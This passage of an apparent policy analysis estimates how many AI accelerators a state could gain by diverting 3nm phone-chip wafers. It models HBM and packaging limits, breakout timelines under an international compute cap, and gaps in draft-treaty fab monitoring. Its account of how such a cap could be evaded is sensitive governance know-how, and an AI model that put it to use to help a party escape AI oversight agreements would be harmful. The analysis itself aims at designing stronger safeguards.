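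New packaging capacity would lag behind the diverted wafers. Chen reported in July that equipment makers need at least seven to nine months to deliver packaging tools, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gave eight months in October. The first diverted wafers would leave the fab after three or four months, so dies from another four or five months of production could pile up before the new tools arrived. The dies could be stored, and a packaging line with enough tools could later work through the backlog.

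Using other packaging companies would be quicker. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia went to Amkor to package some of the H200 accelerators it meant to sell in China. The diversion's 5,000 wafers a month equal about a tenth of the capacity that outside packagers are expected to add. A government could also push less urgent products out of existing lines, but most of those products are accelerators, and replacing one accelerator with another doesn't increase the total.

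### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is harder to increase. Each Rubin has 288 GB, 50% more than the first Blackwell chips, so 0.7 million Rubins would need about 200 million GB. That is about 5% of the roughly 4.4 billion GB of total HBM demand that SemiAnalysis's figures imply for 2026. Making TPUs instead would take even more HBM, because 1.5 million TPU v7s, at 192 GB each, would need over 40% more than 0.7 million Rubins.

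No supplier seems to have even that 5% free. On its October 2026 call, SK Hynix reported requests for more than twice the HBM it could ship, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). But "sold out" includes sales still under negotiation, and signed long-term agreements cover only somewhat more than half of planned capacity in 2027 and 2028. A government able to direct SK Hynix might find much of the remaining capacity legally easier to redirect.

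Reports about the whole industry are similar. In August, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reported that manufacturers had finished much of their negotiation over 2027 capacity. A Chinese article by 鲍 based on the same DIGITIMES reporting, *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份*, makes the stronger claim that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have allocated all their DRAM and HBM for 2027, and that buyers typically get 60–70% of what they wanted.

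Making fewer phones would also free some DRAM, and the companies that make DRAM also make HBM, which consists of DRAM dies. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would release DRAM equal to nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand, measured in bits. But by their figures, a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times as much for HBM4, the type Rubin uses. If used to make HBM4, the released capacity would cover only about 20% of the year's HBM demand.

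The same method works for the 25% diversion of phone wafers.

1. The 109,250 wafers would have made about 63 million phone chips, at 579 per wafer.
2. At an assumed 10 GB of memory per phone, the missing phones free about 630 million GB of DRAM.
3. At four to one, that capacity could make about 158 million GB of HBM4.
4. At 288 GB each, this is enough for 0.55 million Rubins, or 78% of the 0.7 million.

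The result is 63% with 8 GB phones and 94% with 12 GB phones. If the wafers supplied 1.6 million Rubins, as they might without companion chips, the freed memory would cover only about a third of them.

This relief would come slowly and might not come at all without a government order. Memory makers cannot turn finished phone memory into HBM, so they would have to start new wafers with a different design, then stack and test the dies on specialised equipment that is itself scarce. They also have less reason to switch than before. Chiam and colleagues found that profit margins on ordinary DRAM had nearly matched or passed those on HBM, so buyers would need to offer more than the contracted price. They add that Samsung appears to have already planned for a 10–15% fall in consumer devices, and other suppliers probably have too. Some of the memory freed by a diversion could therefore already have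 another buyer.

Accepting lower memory specifications might help sooner. Nvidia reportedly cut Vera Rubin's memory bandwidth by 13% so that more of its suppliers' HBM4 would qualify. A more drastic option is to fit six stacks per accelerator instead of eight. The same memory would then equip a third more accelerators, but each would hold less data and be slower on tasks that move a lot of it.

### How much of a 25% diversion would become accelerators

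The figures above give three cases for the 109,250 diverted wafers, at 6.4 Rubins per wafer. The totals cover a full year of diverted wafers, regardless of how long the wafers take to reach servers.

| Case | Extra HBM, million GB | Extra Rubins | Share of diverted wafers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers keep to their existing bookings | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Memory makers convert the DRAM capacity freed by the missing phones | 158 | 0.55 million | 78% |
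| A government also takes DRAM capacity from other products | 202 | 0.7 million | 100% |

The second and third cases assume that packaging capacity also grows by 4–5%. That is a small increase given how fast CoWoS capacity is expanding, but the diverted dies still need priority for packaging.

The first case is slightly too pessimistic, since suppliers sometimes beat their plans and customers sometimes delay orders. Still, a purely commercial diversion in late 2026 would probably be closer to the first case than to the second. Other AI companies were already waiting for the same memory and packaging, and some would bid for any extra supply whether or not the foundry had diverted wafers.

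The second and third cases need a government with power over memory makers as well as the foundry. The world would gain 0.7 million Rubins, or about 10% more AI wafers at 3nm, and lose 63 million phones, roughly 5% of annual sales. The third case also takes ordinary memory from other devices or servers, when buyers already receive much less than they ask for.

When AI's share of leading-edge wafers is small, diversion can increase its wafer supply faster than packaging and HBM can grow. If AI has 5% of the wafers, diverting 25% of the rest multiplies its supply by 5.75, and packaging and HBM would have to grow by the same factor unless they had large reserves. TrendForce reports that TSMC expects its CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year on average from 2022 to 2027. At 80% a year, a 5.75-fold increase takes about three years. Idle but maintained packaging and memory lines from an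 earlier period of high production could make it much faster.

### Other models of chip capacity

Epoch's component model is the best public check on SemiAnalysis's numbers because Epoch publishes its inputs. Epoch estimates the number of accelerators sold from company revenue, then uses die sizes, yields and memory per chip to estimate what each company consumed. To estimate supply, it divides TSMC's revenue from a node by an assumed wafer price. It repeats the whole calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges.

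For 2025, the method gives about 1.28 million TSMC 3nm wafers, 8% more than SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.19 million. That difference is small for this subject, but the two figures are not fully independent, since both rely on outside estimates of the same secret prices and orders. The price assumption could matter more in 2026. At Epoch's $20,000 per wafer, TSMC's 3nm revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would imply about 220,000 wafers a month, well above the trade press's forecasts for the end of the year. Higher prices are a likelier explanation than output that high. If output was that high, AI's share could differ noticeably from the 60% used here.

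Epoch has not used the model to simulate a diversion. The model's equations would allow it, but they omit processors and network chips, so they would overestimate the number of accelerators per wafer for a complete Nvidia system.

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that an American national project could gather computing power equal to about 27 million of Nvidia's older H100 accelerators by the end of 2027. They extended the trend in Nvidia's revenue and assumed the chips would be available, without modelling wafers. If a Rubin is worth four to nine H100s, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, 0.7 million Rubins would add 10–23% to that total. Berg and Ho also found that pooling existing computing power in one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much as before. By comparison, even a complete diversion at 3nm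 in 2026 would multiply new AI wafer output by only 1.67.

In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt studied the coming decade rather than a single year. They identified a shortage of skilled people as the main obstacle to expanding chip manufacturing, and concluded that manufacturing growth alone is unlikely to bring cumulative computing capacity above 10³⁶ operations by 2034. The shortage matters less for a diversion, which mostly uses engineers who already work in the fab, unless several products move to new lines at once. The 10³⁶ limit is too high to help estimate how many accelerators a diversion would yield. An H100 performs roughly 3 × 10²² operations a year, so reaching the limit would take about 30 trillion H100s a full year. The limit may include improvements in algorithms as well as hardware.

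*GATE* (2025), Epoch's economic model of AI automation, deals with the cost of expanding quickly. It assumes that computing power becomes more expensive the faster the world tries to add it:

cost = Q/(χaH) × [(aIH/Q + 1)^χ − 1]

Q is the existing stock of computing power, H is how much computing power a dollar buys at ordinary prices, and I is what the new hardware would cost at those prices. The constants a and χ set how quickly the extra cost grows. The model uses values of χ above 2, partly because fabs take a long time to build. With illustrative values of a = 1 and χ = 2.5, buyers pay 8% above ordinary prices to increase the stock by 10% in a year, 40% above to increase it by half, and 86% above to double it.

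*GATE* models the whole supply chain as one smooth curve, so a buyer can always get more by paying more. This is reasonable over several years, when companies can build fabs and packaging plants. Within one year, the cost of extra accelerators should rise in steps. Wafers taken from phones are fairly cheap for a government, and DRAM capacity taken from the same phones is the next cheapest source of memory. Once those run out, even a very high price would buy few additional accelerators until new tools arrived.

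## Diversion as a route to breakout under a compute cap

AI chips already take most 3nm wafers in 2026, so moving phone wafers to accelerators would add only modestly to accelerator supply. Under a compute cap, however, the world might make few accelerators while phone chip production continued. A party that abandoned the cap could then multiply its accelerator output by diverting part of a single node's wafer capacity.

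### Treaty provisions on shared fabs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators would have to be in a monitored site.

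Article VI covers production. Inspectors would follow new accelerators from the HBM and logic fabs through packaging, testing and assembly to a declared data centre. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making accelerators. The treaty's governing council could also limit the number of AI chips made each year, so that no party built up enough spare capacity for a rapid breakout.

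The draft's notes say that some of the processes used to make AI chips also make smartphone chips, but describe the two kinds of chip as "easily differentiated". Accelerators have large amounts of HBM and special circuits for multiplying matrices. An inspector can therefore tell what a fab is making now, but not how soon it could make something else. Article VI and its notes don't estimate how long a switch would take.

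Some of the provisions are weaker than they look if foundries can switch capacity from phone chips to AI accelerators. The annual limit applies to finished AI chips, so a foundry could comply while expanding its phone chip lines. Parties would need the council's consensus to transfer AI chipmaking equipment to one another, but they could freely transfer equipment for other advanced chips. An EUV machine can print both kinds of chip, so the consensus requirement would have little effect if parties could register the machine as phone equipment.

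Monitoring also ends once a factory has been repurposed under supervision. A line that switched from accelerators to phone chips might therefore go uninspected just as it became useful for a breakout. Another clause covers factories "potentially producing AI chips", which could keep nearly every leading-edge fab under inspection. The draft leaves the definition to an annex that negotiators would still have to write.

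If monitoring proved infeasible or smuggling could not be prevented, the draft's fallback is to ban new AI chips altogether. Inspectors would then check that fabs made only other chips. The ban would leave the most capacity to divert, but restarting accelerator production would take longer because fabs would not have made accelerators recently.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), recommends tracking AI chips through their narrow supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. It proposes distinguishing AI chips from other chips, as American export rules do. Its executive summary covers how to detect violations, but not how fast a party could increase production after openly leaving the agreement.

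The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's post *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the plan, says that auditors in chip factories would make sure new accelerators went to monitored data centres. It says the chip supply is easy to control because only a few factories can make the chips.

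Plan A would still let the supply of accelerators grow quickly. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, quotes a limit of fourfold growth a year and a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents for the United States in 2032. Under such a cap, AI chips would probably keep a large share of leading-edge wafers, so diverting wafers from consumer chips would add little.

Plan A treats consumer chips as a source of computing power, not of wafers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, training one frontier model would take about 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. If consumer hardware production approached twice its current level, Plan A would limit it with tradable permits or have companies redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. The redesign would not prevent diversion, because a fab could still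 make accelerators instead of phone chips. Neither essay estimates how fast a fab could switch.

### How a cap changes what a party can divert

The trade press expects TSMC to make 180,000 wafers a month on its 3nm process at the end of 2026. If AI chips take 60% of them, 72,000 go to other products. The table compares this split with two cases in which a cap reduces AI's share to 5%, one where the foundry keeps all its lines and one where it closes those that AI chips no longer need.

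| | No cap | Cap, all lines kept | Cap, surplus lines closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wafers a month | 108,000 | 9,000 | 4,000 |
| Other wafers a month, including idle capacity | 72,000 | 171,000 | 72,000 |
| Increase in AI wafer output if 50,000 wafers a month move | 1.5 times | 6.6 times | 14 times |

A cap would therefore leave at least as many wafers to divert as there are today, and possibly more than twice as many. Phone makers might buy some of the capacity no longer used for AI chips, or it might sit idle. Idle capacity would be the easiest to use, because the foundry would not have to take wafers from any customer.

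Packaging and HBM capacity would probably shrink under a compute cap. Phones and PCs keep leading-edge fabs and ordinary memory fabs busy, but nearly all HBM and most CoWoS packaging goes into accelerators. Without accelerator sales, a company would have little reason to maintain the equipment that stacks memory or mounts it beside large dies. It might store, convert or sell the equipment.

The type of cap also affects AI's share of wafers. A limit on the size of training runs might barely affect accelerator production, since data centre operators would still buy accelerators to run existing models. A production limit would lower AI's share directly, and a total ban would lower it the most.

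### An open exit from the cap

Suppose a state with leading-edge fabs announces that it is leaving the cap and immediately orders them to make accelerators. The number of extra accelerators in servers by month T is:

extra accelerators = D × a × (T − L)

- D is the number of wafers diverted each month.
- a is the number of accelerators each wafer supplies.
- L is the delay in months before the first output. Until then, the number of extra accelerators is zero.

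In this scenario, the state diverts 50,000 wafers a month. Each wafer yields eight Rubins and their companion chips, the middle of the earlier range of six to ten, so the state gets 400,000 Rubins a month once output begins. The delays come from the earlier engineering timelines. The early start applies when a design is ready but the line has not recently made it, and the careful start applies when the state must port or create a design.

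The table also compares the extra accelerators with an estimate of the world's installed stock. The 3nm wafers allocated to AI in 2026 could supply about 7 million Rubins if all of them went to Rubin systems. CNAS reports that production of AI computing power is growing more than threefold a year. At threefold growth, total production to date is about one and a half times the latest year's output, so the stock at the end of 2026 would equal roughly 10 million Rubins. The estimate leaves out accelerators from 5nm lines but includes some wafers that will not reach servers until 2027.

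| Situation when the state leaves | Delay, months | Extra Rubins by month 12 | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line already makes the accelerator | 5–7 | 2.0–2.8 million | 20–28% |
| The design is ready, but this line has not recently made it | 6–9 | 1.2–2.4 million | 12–24% |
| The design exists only for another node | 17–29 | 0 | 0% |
| No usable design exists | 27–41 | 0 | 0% |
| The line already makes the accelerator, but packaging is scarce | 5–7 | 0.3–0.4 million | 3–4% |

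The last row assumes that the cap has reduced packaging capacity to what permitted accelerators need, plus a spare 5,000 CoWoS wafers a month. At 12 Rubins per CoWoS wafer and a 98% yield, the spare capacity can finish 59,000 Rubins a month. Finishing all 400,000 would take about 34,000 CoWoS wafers a month. The other dies would have to wait for new packaging tools, which take seven to nine months to arrive and so would add little to the 12-month total.

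HBM could be an even tighter limit. The middle case of 2.4 million Rubins needs about 690 million GB of it, which would take more than three years to produce if the cap had cut HBM production to a twentieth of 2026's level. Converting the DRAM capacity freed by making fewer phones would eventually cover about three-fifths of the need. In the first year, a reserve of finished HBM would help much more than this conversion.

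Between months 12 and 24, the absolute gap between having a design and having none grows. By month 24, the line that already made the accelerator has supplied 6.8 to 7.6 million Rubins, a line with a ported design has supplied at most 2.8 million, and a line that needs a new design has still supplied none. These figures assume that packaging and HBM have caught up.

Using six or ten Rubins per wafer in the formula, instead of eight, changes every result by a quarter. Each extra month of delay, for example from queues at a new bottleneck, reduces output by 400,000 Rubins. The formula assumes that the foundry moves all 50,000 wafers on the first day and that yield stays constant, so it probably overestimates output from a line that has not made an accelerator for years.

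The exit would also reduce the supply of phones, unless the wafers came from idle lines. If all 50,000 wafers came from phone chip production, supply would fall by about 29 million phones a month, over a quarter of normal sales, once the fab finished the phone wafers already in production.

### Whether the extra accelerators would matter

The draft treaty's training limit is so low that accelerators made from one month of diverted wafers could exceed it in minutes. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. If a Rubin is worth four to nine H100s, 400,000 Rubins working together would take roughly five to ten minutes. But a state leaving the treaty could take back control of the accelerators already in its monitored data centres instead of waiting for diverted wafers.

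Scher and colleagues recognise that leaving existing accelerators in place might make breakout time too short. They want to gather the chips in declared sites partly so that other parties can disable them if necessary. Diversion would matter more after such an attack, because the state would need to replace the accelerators it had lost. It would also matter in a contest lasting longer than a year.

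The answer also depends on the age of the existing stock of AI chips. Scher and colleagues give AI chips a useful life of only a few years, so several years into a production ban, even 300,000 new Rubins might be a large share of the world's working accelerators. By then, though, the leaving state would probably have to port an old design or create a new one, and would have no new chips in servers after 12 months.

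Diversion could matter much sooner for a state with a small stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. China's stock was therefore about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 0.2 to 0.5 million Rubins. If a state with a stock that size could make Rubins, it could roughly double its computing power within a year, even with packaging limiting its output.

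Other parties would have several months to respond before the first extra accelerators arrived. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. A less violent response could be to stop supplying parts, chemicals and maintenance for the fabs, because no single country makes everything a leading-edge fab needs.

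Rivals could also divert their own wafers. If a rival has the same capacity and delay but starts r months later, the first state's lead settles at D × a × r. With a one-month head start in this scenario, the lead is 400,000 Rubins, or about 4% of the estimated world stock. Openly leaving the cap therefore gives a lasting advantage mainly to a party with more fabs, more packaging capacity or a better design than its rivals.

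### Who could leave the cap this way

Taiwan comes closest to being able to carry out the scenario because it has the fabs and CoWoS lines, though it would need South Korean HBM. But it is unlikely to leave a cap that both Washington and Beijing support, because it depends on the United States for its security.

Taiwan might not formally join the treaty, because many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its position under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under an arrangement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement would let inspectors into TSMC's fabs.

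Using those fabs for an American breakout would require Taiwan's consent. Astral Codex Ten describes the countries with chip factories, other than the United States and China, as client states that the two powers control closely. That may hold for inspections that both powers want, but it is less convincing for a breakout, because Taiwan would face China's first response.

The United States could divert much less on its own territory. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4nm chips for both Apple and Nvidia, so it could switch between them with little preparation (I-Connect007, *TSMC Fast-Tracks Advanced Chip Technology at Arizona Plant Amid Rising AI Demand*, describes its production for both companies). But TrendForce (2025) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's estimate that the Arizona site met only 7% of American chip demand. If the fab moved 10,000 wafers a month and each wafer supplied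 eight of Nvidia's older Blackwell chips, the United States would gain about half a million chips in the first year, provided it could still get packaging and HBM from Asia.

China has the legal power and political control to divert capacity, but worse technology. American export controls prevent Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made abroad, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, so their accelerators have to come from domestic fabs. Huawei designs both phone processors and accelerators, and the Chinese foundry SMIC makes both, which would make diversion simple to organise.

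The diverted wafers would be less useful, though. DeepSeek researchers found Huawei's Ascend 910C to be 60% as good as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. By that measure, one Rubin is equivalent to about 7 to 15 Ascends. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted that HBM would become Huawei's bottleneck, in which case extra logic wafers would not help much. Analysts cited in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* think China will probably stay behind the United States in both chip quality and quantity through 2030.

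A coalition of the United States, Taiwan and South Korea could come close to the full scenario. Its members would have to agree on the exit, whose phone wafers to take and who would own the accelerators. Those negotiations could delay the start more than any contract with a phone maker would.

### Remedies and their cost to consumers

Cap designers could reduce D, lower the number of accelerators a party can finish, increase L, or give other parties earlier warning.

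Foundries already record which mask set each batch of wafers uses, so inspectors could compare the number of wafers started for each product with an agreed plan. Because a wafer spends three to four months in the fab, a check at the start would reveal extra accelerator production months earlier than a check at the packaging plant. It would also show other parties how much capacity a state could divert if it left the agreement.

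Records of wafer counts would cost consumers almost nothing, but foundries would object that the counts reveal their yields and their customers' plans. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey of ways to detect tampering during chip production, proposes neutral verification bodies and data-sharing methods that protect confidential information. Both could be adapted to wafer counts. IFP has published a method for judging whether accelerators made for China use capacity that would otherwise make chips for American customers. Official records could replace the estimates that such methods rely on. However, records would not slow a state that openly abandoned the compute cap, since it could expel the inspectors.

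**Limits on packaging and HBM.** A treaty could limit production capacity for AI-chip packaging and HBM, and ban large reserves of finished HBM. In the scenario, scarce packaging cuts the first year's output by about 85%. Consumers would lose little, because phones need neither. They might gain, since making HBM uses manufacturing capacity that could supply memory for phones and PCs. CNAS cites forecasts that the memory shortage will shrink the PC market by 11% and the phone market by 13% in 2026.

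Designers could get around the limit by building accelerators without HBM, such as Nvidia's Rubin CPX, announced in 2025, which uses graphics memory instead. Such chips suit some AI work but are slower on tasks that move a lot of data, so the limit would still reduce what a breakout could achieve. Some server and network chips also need advanced packaging, and a strict limit would raise their prices. The more serious weakness is that the limit would delay a breakout by only about a year unless the treaty also controlled packaging tools.

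**No production-ready designs.** If no accelerator design is ready for the nodes that make phone chips, L rises to at least 12 months and the first-year total falls to zero. But any accelerator a cap permits is itself a production-ready design. A cap could address this by permitting accelerators only on an older node that most phone chips no longer use. A state could then divert the remaining wafers on that node immediately, but it would have to port the design before it could use the newer lines.

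This would indirectly hurt consumers, because AI services would run on slower chips that use more electricity. The rule would also be hard to enforce, since inspectors can watch a company destroy its masks but can't be sure it has deleted every copy of the design. AI design tools weaken the rule further. If they reduced design time to zero, accelerators could be ready after six to ten months with an early start.

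Shutting down leading-edge production would remove the wafers that a state could divert. *Systematically Dismantle the AI Compute Supply Chain* (2026) proposes an international agreement to do this, with governments buying out the companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding the infrastructure might take a decade or more if the supply chain and existing chips were decommissioned. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A suggested 10 to 20 years, including the time to train cutting-edge AI again.

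*Systematically Dismantle* argues that consumers would mainly give up AI, because phones and laptops have improved little in recent years. This is only partly convincing, because older nodes can make good phone processors but replacing the leading edge with them would take time. Chiam and colleagues expected phones to use 437,000 3nm wafers in 2026, which could supply processors for about 250 million phones at the earlier yield estimate. Phone makers would have to redesign those processors for older, less efficient nodes, and the older fabs might not have room for them.

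A reader of The Real Artificial Intelligence, the blog that published the proposal, objected that medicine, finance and scientific research also depend on computing. Existing computers would keep working and older fabs could make replacements, so the loss would be gradual. But it would affect far more people than a limit on HBM would.

In the discussion of Plan A, the commenter who favoured dismantling the supply chain expected that to cause a huge stock-market crash, though he thought announcing Plan A would cause one 30–50% as large. One reply was that dismantling is plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 accelerators would give its owner a greater advantage in a world that had stopped making them.

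Limits on packaging and HBM, combined with wafer records, provide the most delay for the least cost to consumers. They suit a cap whose members could respond within a year. Closing fabs makes sense only if members want a breakout time of a decade and accept the cost to phone and computer buyers.
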